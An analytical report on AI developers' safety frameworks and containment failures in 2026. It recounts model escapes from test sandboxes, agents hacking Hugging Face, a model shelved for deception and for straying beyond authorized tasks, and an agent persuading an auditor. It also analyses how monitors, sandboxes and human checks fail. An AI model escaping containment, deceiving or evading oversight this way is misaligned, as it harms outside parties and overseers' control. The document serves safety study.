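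OpenAI made a more concrete promise in its first framework, the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. It said it would hold safety drills and maintain a fast-track process for emergencies. It may have held drills for some emergencies, but probably not for an escape like the one in 2026, because the on-call staff didn't know what to do.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that developers do follow their safety plans. OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026, a month before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in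 November.

Here managers accepted a bad test result and gave up a launch date, which NASA's managers failed to do with Challenger. But the choice was easier because OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face attack, and another incident with a model it knew was deceptive would have been very hard to explain. The delay also turned out to be short. Jain spoke of company standards, which may be separate from the framework or stricter than it, so the decision is better evidence of OpenAI's judgment that month than of any binding rule.

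This evidence can't give a compliance rate, because developers do not publish how often their commitments applied. Late documents are also overrepresented among the known cases because they are easier to spot than undisclosed missing safeguards, which would matter far more.

### Rewriting a promise before it comes due

In its first framework, in 2023, Anthropic wrote that its rules implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026. The current version makes recommendations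 for the whole industry but says Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Other developers have also revised their frameworks, in both directions.

| Revision | Before | After | Developer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Test for dangerous capabilities every three months | Test every six months | Rushed tests are worse |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Release highly capable models with sufficient safeguards, which OpenAI may relax if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | A competitor's release could change the overall risk |
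| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Review the safety case before an outside launch | Also review it before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research | Internal use can be dangerous too |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Do not train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Follow the strictest recommendations only when confident that relevant competitors do | A developer that pauses alone may leave the least careful ones to set the pace |

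Anthropic argues that the risk to the world depends on all developers together, and that if it paused and others did not, it would lose the means to do safety research and the public would be no safer. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the policy defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The employee accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic in the essay's LessWrong discussion replied that Anthropic employees had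 spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, never of following it only if every other company did the same. The critic argued that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it had applied all along. According to thezvi, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before a pause was required, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise. But a developer that pauses loses mainly by falling behind competitors, so a promise that lapses when competitors press ahead protects the public only when the developer has little to lose by pausing. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and it did pause some training for several weeks after the 2026 incidents, when no clause required it to.

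Barkett and colleagues suggest judging a revision by what prompted it. By that test, Anthropic's February 2026 revision looks like drift, since the company gave competition as the reason. Google DeepMind's revision looks more like learning. The test is a little unfair to Anthropic, because noticing that a promise to act alone might backfire is also a kind of learning.

Anthropic added some duties in the same rewrite. It must now publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and since April 2026 an independent trust that helps oversee the company has had the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. The roadmap goals are "not hard commitments", and one of the first that Anthropic reported meeting only required it to launch some research projects. The risk reports have been more useful. Anthropic disclosed the missing filters on its contractors' platforms in the August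 report. The old promise had not exposed the problem, although it was in force for most of the time the filters were off.

SaferAI found that several developers measure their risk against competitors' and warned that standards could fall across the industry as a result. If two developers each promise to hold back a dangerous model as long as the other does, they keep their promises whether both hold back or both release. The outcome depends largely on what each believes about the other, so a false rumor that one has relaxed its safeguards could lead both to release. Such promises need someone outside both companies who can report what each is doing.

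Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) complained that a "moving goalpost" had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They gave no company better than a C- for its plans to prevent catastrophe. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), no company got above a D for these plans, but the grades rest on reviewers' judgment, so this slight improvement may mean little.

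### Assessors inside the companies

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research onto its premises. It first planned for two days, but invited them back twice after they said their data was incomplete, for a total of six days. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

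The terms of the visit limited what the investigators could find. OpenAI agreed to seven questions about the agents' behavior. It set the dates they could cover and excluded the earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did in July, but not why staff who saw a leak in May had let it continue. They could not run the model chiefly responsible, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

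OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators admit that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their findings. Their candor makes the report more believable, but investigators who rely on companies to invite them back cannot be fully independent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

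Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels according to how much the auditors have to take on trust. They place the best existing practice at the lowest level. At the second level, auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole as well as its models. Auditors could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, as they would if a sandbox gained a new connection after passing inspection.

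Some assessors have since begun working inside developers for longer periods. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

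A resident assessor might well have helped at OpenAI in May. One team knew about the leak while another was deciding what to do about alerts, and an outsider who talks to both teams can connect what they know. This would depend on the agreed scope, because an assessor with access only to test results would have seen none of it. It would be even harder for six people at Anthropic to notice that a filter was off at a data-labeling vendor. The right to ask for a delay also matters, because a warning about a model does much less good once the model is on sale.

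The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic wants it there, whereas the law puts examiners in a bank and the bank cannot send them away.

### The firings at OpenAI

Employees see far more of a company's work than any visitor does. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to AP's *OpenAI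 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to brief an outside evaluator could, with good intentions, share more than the rules allow. The company could then punish the breach because it broke the rules or because of what METR learned. Outsiders cannot tell which reason it was without the investigation's findings or the messages.

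The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. The three wrote in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. A researcher who notices a leaking sandbox, but is unsure whether they may tell an assessor, now has a reason to keep quiet. By contrast, the sailors who could halt flights on an aircraft carrier knew that nobody would punish them for a false alarm. OpenAI could restore some confidence by writing down exactly what staff may tell its new embedded assessors and letting the assessors publish that rule.

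### Fines and investigations

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models without an invitation from the developer, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum fine is much smaller, at $1 million per violation, and it is unclear what counts as a violation when a developer's framework is vague. A similar law takes effect in New York in January.

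The Commission may soon use these powers. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, possibly within the month. Investigators with legal powers can demand the internal messages and decisions that METR's team had no mandate to examine. But some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, including the tests in which the models escaped. If they are right, the Commission could penalize a company for releasing a model carelessly, but not for careless testing before the release.

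The Commission also has to learn of an incident before it can investigate. It is pursuing Anthropic and OpenAI over incidents that both companies disclosed, but Google told the public about Gemini's break-ins only when a newspaper asked. If the companies that report their failures are the ones that get investigated, others will report less, unless the Commission treats concealment as a worse offense than the incident itself.

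## How to count implementation failure in a safety plan

An estimate of how likely a containment plan is to fail will usually be too low if it is based on the plan alone, because it leaves out the chance that people will not carry the plan out.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, described a more general version of this problem. Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, that is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the chance that an argument has a serious flaw is usually far greater than one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

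P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Say there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even that may flatter the report. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that the leading journals do, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction.

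The formula also works if A means that the safeguards work as described. Suppose a working sandbox has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting a model out during a test. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 100 chance that the sandbox is not working, perhaps because someone left a connection open, in which case a model gets out one time in ten. The total chance of escape is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 1 in 900. These numbers are invented, but for any safeguard that is very good on paper, most of the risk comes from the chance that it is not working.

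More than 90% of the risk in this example comes from the faulty sandbox, so a tenfold improvement in the design would lower the total only to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the chance that someone sets up the sandbox wrongly would lower it to about 1 in 1,700. Adding a monitor that stops nine in ten escapes from a faulty sandbox would lower it to about 1 in 5,000, if the monitor itself works.

Ord and colleagues also split the soundness of an argument into its theory, model and calculations, so that an analyst can look for errors in each. A safeguard can similarly be split into design and implementation. Ord and colleagues could treat calculation errors as independent of whether the theory is right, but a safeguard's design affects its implementation, because people are more likely to skip or botch a burdensome safeguard. Suppose the sandbox is so complicated that engineers set it up wrongly 1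 time in 20. The chance of an escape is then about 1 in 200. A simpler sandbox might let a model out five times as often when set up correctly, but if engineers set it up wrongly only 1 time in 200, the chance of an escape is about 1 in 1,000.

Extra uncertainty should usually raise an estimate of failure that is close to zero, because such an estimate has almost no room to fall. Ord and colleagues make this point while accepting that, in general, uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate as raise it. The case for raising the estimate is even stronger for safeguards, because mistakes such as leaving a connection open do not make a sandbox safer. The correction matters much less if a plan's estimated chance of failure is already 10%.

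It is harder to find a basis for the 1 in 100 figure. Anthropic's search of its test records counted break-ins, not open connections, and one mistake in a contractor's setup can affect many runs. Error rates from other kinds of work give only a rough idea. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply a wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though patients' lives may depend on it, and audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. Compared with those rates, 1 in 100 is not a pessimistic guess for a step that an engineer does by hand.

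### Human error rates

The nuclear industry has spent decades estimating rates of human error. In human reliability analysis, an analyst splits a job into tasks, gives each task a base error rate, and adjusts the rate for working conditions. The 1983 handbook for one of the oldest methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), lists error rates for particular tasks, such as 1 in 1,000 for misreading a digital display. SPAR-H, a simpler method based on THERP, uses only two base rates. It assumes that under normal conditions people get 1 in 100 diagnoses and 1 in 1,000 simple actions wrong. The analyst then multiplies the rate by up to eight factors. The table gives some of the multipliers.

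| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Barely enough time | 10 | 10 |
| Extra time | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| High stress | 2 | 2 |
| Extreme stress | 5 | 5 |
| Little experience or training | 10 | 3 |
| Incomplete procedures | 20 | 20 |
| Missing or misleading displays | 50 | 50 |
| Poor communication and management | 2 | 5 |

Suppose an on-call engineer has to work out whether an alarm means that a sandbox is leaking. The base rate for a wrong diagnosis is 1 in 100. If the engineer has barely enough time and is under high stress, the analyst multiplies that rate by 10 for the time and by 2 for the stress, which gives 20%. If the written procedure is also incomplete, as OpenAI's seems to have been in June 2026, the analyst multiplies by another 20 and gets 4, which has to be rescaled because a probability can't exceed 1.

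Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced where the multipliers came from. Blackman had helped to develop SPAR-H. The developers took many of the multipliers from THERP's tables and used their own judgment to match THERP's tasks to their categories. THERP had no figure for how well a crew works together, so in 1995 they reasoned that a badly coordinated crew was like an untrained one and chose a multiplier of 10. Later versions of this factor also cover management and use multipliers of 2 and 5, based partly on another method. The weak basis for these figures is a problem for applying SPAR-H to AI developers, because poor communication between teams caused so much of the damage at OpenAI. Boring and Blackman concede that the factors' effects may not multiply, and that the method cannot guarantee valid estimates.

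*The International HRA Empirical Study*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, compared such predictions with what operators did. Fourteen licensed crews handled simulated accidents at a laboratory in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had not seen the results, predicted how often the crews would fail. In the standard version of one accident, a ruptured steam generator tube, all 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator. When some radiation readings were also missing, 7 crews failed.

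The analysts' estimates for the same task varied widely from method to method, and some were much too low for the hardest tasks. Many analysts could not rank the tasks correctly by difficulty. None of the methods was consistently cautious, so a regulator cannot simply choose a cautious one. Crews with the same emergency procedures also differed more than analysts usually assume. Since experts did this badly with trained crews in a control room, there is little reason to trust an estimated error rate for an AI developer's on-call staff to within a factor of ten.

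The methods do at least make an analyst write down who has to notice what, and how much time they have. THERP's rates for misdiagnosing a fault in a control room fall from 1 in 10 when the crew has 20 minutes to 1 in 100 with half an hour, 1 in 1,000 with an hour and 1 in 10,000 with a day. The exact figures deserve little trust, but extra time plausibly helps a great deal. If an engineer is allowed to pause a run before investigating it, they can spend a day on a decision they might otherwise have to make in half an hour.

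### Small risks over a long time

If a safeguard has a 1% chance of failing in any week, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 41% (1 − 0.99^52). Over five years, that chance rises to 93%. To keep it below 1% a year, the weekly chance of failure would have to be about 1 in 5,200.

This assumes that failure is equally likely every week, whatever happened before, which is not quite right because staff who have just had a scare will probably be careful for a while. It also ignores how long each failure lasts. Suppose that the safeguard stays broken until someone tests and repairs it, and that people are equally likely to break it however often it is tested. If they test it once a year, it will be broken about 22% of the time on average. Testing it weekly reduces that to about 0.5%, and testing it daily to less than 0.1%.

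Testing the sandbox yearly would put the chance of an escape at about 1 in 45 per test, and testing it weekly would put it at about 1 in 1,700. The known lapses at Anthropic lasted for months, and testing more often is probably a cheaper way to address this than trying to stop engineers from ever making the mistake.

### Layers that fail together

Developers can also add a second layer. Two layers that each fail 1 time in 100 will both fail 1 time in 10,000 if their failures are independent. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers have used since the 1970s, drops that assumption. It supposes that a share β (beta) of each layer's failures have a cause that disables the other layer as well. If each layer fails with probability Q, both fail with probability

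βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that separate failures coincide. If Q is 1 in 100 and β is one tenth, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 900. The second layer therefore makes the system about nine times safer, rather than the hundred times expected if the layers failed independently. Adding a third layer with the same weakness would lower the probability of failure only to about 1 in 1,000, while keeping two layers and halving β would lower it to about 1 in 1,700.

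All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from one firm, Irregular. Four independent mistakes with a 1 in 100 chance each would have a combined chance of 1 in 100 million. With a single cause, the right figure is much closer to 1 in 100. Irregular also worked for Anthropic's competitors, so a developer that felt safer because its competitors had run similar tests without trouble was partly counting one firm's work several times.

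The result depends heavily on β, and AI developers have almost no data on it, but nuclear plants do. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used US records from 2006 to 2020 to estimate that, for one common type of pump, about 1.1% of failures to start would affect both pumps in a pair. The figure is 1.9% for failures with human causes, such as poor maintenance or ignoring a procedure, and 3.5% for those with environmental causes, such as debris or heat. These percentages count failure events, whereas β counts each pump's failures, so β would be about twice as high. Across all types of equipment, however, human causes are no more likely than average to disable two components at once.

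A β of one tenth may still be reasonable for AI developers, even if the pump figures make it look too pessimistic. Those pumps belong to an industry that has studied shared failures for decades, and its recorded cases fell from about 33 a year around 2000 to about three a year in 2017–2020. AI developers' layers can share a contractor, a login or, as with Anthropic's missing filters, a single setting.

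THERP uses a similar formula when the second layer is a person checking someone else's work. If a reviewer would normally miss a fault with probability k, the same reviewer misses a fault that a colleague has already missed with probability a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence between them. THERP sets a at 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. A reviewer who normally misses 1% of faults would miss about 6% of the faults a colleague has missed at low dependence, and about half at high dependence.

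Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the handbook gave no documented basis for these levels and recommended revising them. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park's preliminary estimates, from student operators on a simulator, range from 20% to 100%, but each depends on only one or two cases in which both actions failed.

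The formula can also be applied to AI data. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the paid testers missed 86% of all the commands but 95% of those missed by auto mode, the automatic check. This gives a degree of dependence of about 60%. The estimate is uncertain because only 116 commands got past auto mode, but it suggests that a developer shouldn't multiply the two failure rates as if the layers were independent.

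A first failure does not always make a second more likely. In one of the NRC scenarios, some crews missed the first deadline for starting an emergency cooling procedure, but all of them started it before the core would have been damaged. Most analysts had thought a crew that failed once was likely to fail again. They had not allowed enough for the new information crews received in between.

### Safety cases that cover the people

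A safety case is a good place for such estimates because it has to set out what its claim of safety depends on. Google DeepMind argued in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that a scheming model would need both great skill at acting covertly and an understanding of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini did not have enough of both. One premise was that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm unless they are extremely good at hiding their actions.

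*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no proper evidence for that premise and gave counterexamples. In July 2024, for instance, the security firm CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million computers. Access to a system that reached millions of machines and a failure of the usual checks were enough to cause this, without anyone hiding anything.

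The reviewers also wanted to know which teams would use Gemini, for what, and under whose oversight. DeepMind wrote that the case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The published case lacked a hazard analysis and an account of how long it would remain valid, though DeepMind may have had both. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a decision or had written it as research, so the gaps in the document do not necessarily reflect gaps in the company's practice.

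A safety case that covered execution would support the claim that a sandbox has no route to the internet with the result of a recent test from inside it, the name of the person who ran the test, and a list of changes since then. It would also include who is watching the alarms tonight, whether that person is allowed to stop the run, and what would invalidate each claim, such as a new contractor or a rebuilt server. Ontario's surgical checklists suggest that a signed form would be weak evidence for any of this, so someone else should be able to repeat the test.

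### Hazard analysis with STPA

Anyone writing a safety case needs to work out how people might fail to do their part before arguing that they will do it. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used in aviation and other hazardous industries, provides a procedure for this. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what, including people and teams as well as software. For each action on the diagram, the analyst asks whether it could cause harm if nobody takes it, or if someone takes it wrongly, at the wrong time, or for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen.

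The table applies these questions to two actions that matter in AI tests. Several entries describe events at Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026.

| | Sealing a sandbox | Pausing a run after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does it | Each company thinks the other has closed the connection | Staff assume that the alarm is part of a hacking test |
| Someone does it wrongly | An engineer blocks one route and overlooks another | Staff pause one run while the same model continues in others |
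| Wrong time | An engineer closes the connection after the test has begun | Staff pause the run after agents have attacked an outside company |
| Wrong duration | An engineer reopens the connection for maintenance and forgets it | Staff restart the run before they have found the fault |

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) tried the method on a safety case sketched by Tomek Korbak and colleagues. In that case, a company uses an AI agent for internal research without knowing whether it can trust the agent, and wants to prevent it from leaking the company's code. In one scenario, the security team notices an attempt but delays shutting the agent down. Mylius suggests several causes: staff are under pressure to finish important research, they think closer monitoring will be enough, they underestimate the harm, and the security team has no authority to overrule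 research managers.

In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. The agent can present arguments to the auditor, the same auditor deals with the agent repeatedly, and nobody checks the auditor's decisions. A company could fix each of these weaknesses without any advance in AI research, for example by rotating its auditors.

About nine months after Mylius published the first scenario, something similar happened at OpenAI. On-call staff let a leaking run continue, although they may have misunderstood the alarm rather than acted under pressure.

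This was a desk exercise, so it shows less than a trial at a developer would. Mylius had no inside information, and Korbak and colleagues had not meant their sketch to be complete, so there were bound to be gaps. The diagram also includes no outside contractor, and the analyst asks the four questions only about people on the diagram, so anyone who used it as it stands would have missed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Mylius grants that other systematic methods might find the same problems.

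Better evidence comes from a pilot at Google, although it dealt with the reliability of ordinary services, not AI safety. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google thinks that finding them earlier would have prevented at least four major incidents. Such benefits are easy to overestimate in hindsight. But Mylius proposes that a developer start with one or two people and a single threat, and any large developer could run a trial that small to find out whether the method works for them.

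### Tests, defaults and authority to stop

Engineers can automate some of the testing. A small program inside every sandbox could try to reach an outside address every few minutes and end the run if it succeeds. This would have caught the open connection in Irregular's tests, but not the leak at OpenAI, where agents went through a package server that was supposed to be there. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run supervised escape attempts with a capable model, which should find more routes like that one.

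Drills test the people who would carry out the plan. The experiments at Halden are a good pattern to copy because the researchers ran an easy and a hard version of the same accident. If they had run only the easy one, they would have seen 14 successes and might have concluded that the crews were ready. Even for the easy version, 14 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, since 14 crews that each had a 19% chance of failing would all succeed about 5% of the time. A hard drill for an AI developer might simulate a sandbox leak on a Sunday, when the logs are unavailable and the manager who can stop the run is on a plane. The company could time how long staff take to recognize the leak and to stop every copy of the model.

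Defaults matter because people forget things. If a sandbox has no internet access unless someone grants it, the worst result of a forgotten step is a test that does not run, whereas forgetting to block access that is on by default leaves the sandbox open. Engineers will still open connections on purpose and forget to close them, so every exception should expire automatically. If the setting that switched off Anthropic's filters had expired after 30 days, somebody would have had to renew it about ten times to keep the filters off for eleven months.

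A rule for stopping runs can compare the expected losses from pausing and from continuing. Suppose pausing for a false alarm wastes C hours of work, and ignoring a real leak does harm equivalent to losing L hours. If the alarm is real with probability p, pausing is worthwhile when p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + L). If C is 10 hours and L is 10,000, staff should pause whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 0.1%, so they should pause even for many alarms that they correctly believe are false.

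That is hard to sustain if the monitor raises a hundred alarms a day, since nobody would get any testing done. A developer would have to improve the monitor before it could enforce the rule. The developer would also have to protect staff who stop a run over a false alarm, because people can easily count the wasted hours but usually can't see the disaster that a pause prevents.

### Planning for less effort than hoped

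People who write a safety plan seldom know how hard others will try to carry it out. A developer that is short of money or afraid of a competitor may do the minimum. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Mylius cites, thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, partly because it is so hard to make security good enough.

Suppose that the chance of a faulty sandbox is 1 in 100 at a careful developer, 1 in 20 at an ordinary one and 3 in 10 at a careless one. With the other numbers as before, the chances of an escape are about 1 in 900, 1 in 200 and 1 in 33. If half of developers are ordinary, a quarter are careful and a quarter are careless, the average chance of an escape is about 1 in 100, and the careless developers account for nearly three quarters of it. Someone who assumed that every developer was ordinary would underestimate the risk by half.

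Planners should therefore ask what each safeguard would achieve at a company that makes little effort. A safe default in software that every developer uses would still help there, but a review board would not help much because the company would probably ignore it. Government plans need a fallback too. For example, a plan for chip controls that needs 40 more officers abroad should specify which buyers to check first if Congress does not fund the officers.

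Writing down minimum safeguards is risky because a company may treat the fallback as the plan. One way to avoid this is to limit which models a developer may test and run to those its safeguards are enough for. A developer that can manage only the simplest safeguards would then be limited to models that need no more than those. Safety frameworks are supposed to work this way, and they have the same weakness, because the developer can rewrite the rule.

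### Response plans

Even a careful developer could lose control of a model, and people would then need to know what to do. For accidents, such as AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that people install in advance and can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. An AI that deliberately resists control would adapt to any fixed response, so for this case Gruetzemacher proposes increasingly severe steps. Responders would first isolate particular systems. They might then shut down networks and data centers and, to prevent human extinction or something comparable, cut off power and accept catastrophic damage.

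These measures require different amounts of political effort. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political effort, whereas the harsher steps would need legal authority at the level of national security. An official who expects a power cut to kill many people will hesitate to order one. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient. This would also help in other disasters, and it does not depend on agreement about how dangerous AI is.

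Gruetzemacher leaves out how people would detect and confirm an incident, and suggests that the response should work even if they do this poorly, which seems too optimistic. Gruetzemacher also warns that people should remove a threat before they relax containment, but they have to recognize the threat first. OpenAI's leaders had not recognized it when tests resumed on the rebuilt server.

A response plan is also a series of tasks, and people can fail at any of them. Someone has to notice the incident, recognize how serious it is, reach a person with authority, get a decision, and carry it out. If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the plan succeeds only 59% of the time. An automatic circuit breaker removes several of the steps, which is a strong argument for using one, although someone must still install and maintain it.

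Gruetzemacher lists several other response plans from 2025 and 2026, including proposals from RAND and Apollo Research. Nobody knows how well governments would carry them out. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, judged in 2025 that governments were not ready for a major AI incident within the next one to three years. Mylius suggests that developers share the scenarios from their hazard analyses with governments for use in exercises. Such an exercise could start with a late-night phone call to find out how long it takes to reach someone who can order a data center to shut down.

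## Does unreliable implementation defeat the case for containment?

Developers can make lapses rarer, but they cannot rule them out. Some people take this to mean that any attempt to contain a dangerous AI will fail in the end, however good the plan. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Containment has to hold for as long as the AI system is dangerous.
2. The people and institutions that maintain containment fail at some steady rate.
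3. A sufficiently capable system will exploit a failure.
4. At least one such failure will do harm that nobody can undo.
5. Therefore, containment will eventually fail disastrously.

Most of this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who ran the AI-box experiments and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he compares a powerful AI to a nuclear core that melts down unless people actively maintain the features that keep it safe. He thinks people must succeed on the "first critical try", because a misaligned AI at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. He also thinks boxing can work only on relatively weak systems, since "the human operators are not secure systems". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.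 In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they add that serious mistakes are common even among careful rocket engineers with lives at stake.

None of these texts claims that institutions fail at a steady rate, but the conclusion depends on something similar. If the risk stays constant, disaster becomes almost certain given enough time. Disaster may never happen if the danger lasts only a few years or if failures become rarer quickly enough.

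Yudkowsky and Soares also object to the design of containment, and this objection would stand even if nobody ever made a mistake. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they accept that burying the computers under a dozen meters of concrete would contain an AI, but call the result "safe, but useless". If people want the AI to invent new technology, somebody has to carry out instructions they do not fully understand, and the AI then acts on the world through that person. The objection is persuasive for an AI far more intelligent than its operators. It is less persuasive for a model that a developer isolates for a month of tests, because the developer needs little from it except test scores.

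### How long containment has to last

If containment has a steady 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 3% chance of failing within three years and a 63% chance within a century. Much therefore depends on whether containment is meant to be permanent or to give researchers time to find a better solution. In the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay setting out MIRI's position, one commenter judged that three years of work with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover look about three times less likely. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they leave open, which are what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity.

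Yudkowsky replies that the danger continues after one developer gets through it. He expects that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to. If five developers each have to contain such a system for three years, with a 1% chance of failure each year, the chance that at least one fails is about 14%, and latecomers may be less careful than the leader. Temporary containment is a good plan only if someone finds a safer method in that time and the other developers adopt it.

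### Whether failures become rarer

Commercial aviation shows how far an industry can reduce its failures. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from about 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk roughly halved every nine years. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves credit the US regulator, the FAA, with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours.

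Eventual failure is not inevitable if the failure rate keeps halving. If the yearly rate starts at r and halves every T years, the expected number of failures over all future time is rT/ln 2, or about 1.44rT, and the chance of never failing is e^(−1.44rT). Starting at 1% a year and improving as fast as aviation did, containment would have an 88% chance of never failing. Starting at 10%, it would have a 27% chance, so an industry that starts out careless may not survive long enough to improve.

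Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people learn only from accidents they survive and understand. In 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers knew the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Fifteen of the next 16 missions succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developer retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

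That is a fair description of how developers have dealt with misbehaving models, but it doesn't fit human mistakes nearly as well. Finding an open internet connection doesn't require understanding Claude's internals, and Anthropic could explain how that one arose. Getting organizations to act on what they find is harder. OpenAI's staff saw a leak in May and were still dealing with its consequences in July, whereas Anthropic found its own break-ins three days after a competitor's public disclosure. Aviation improved partly because investigators publish their findings for every airline to read.

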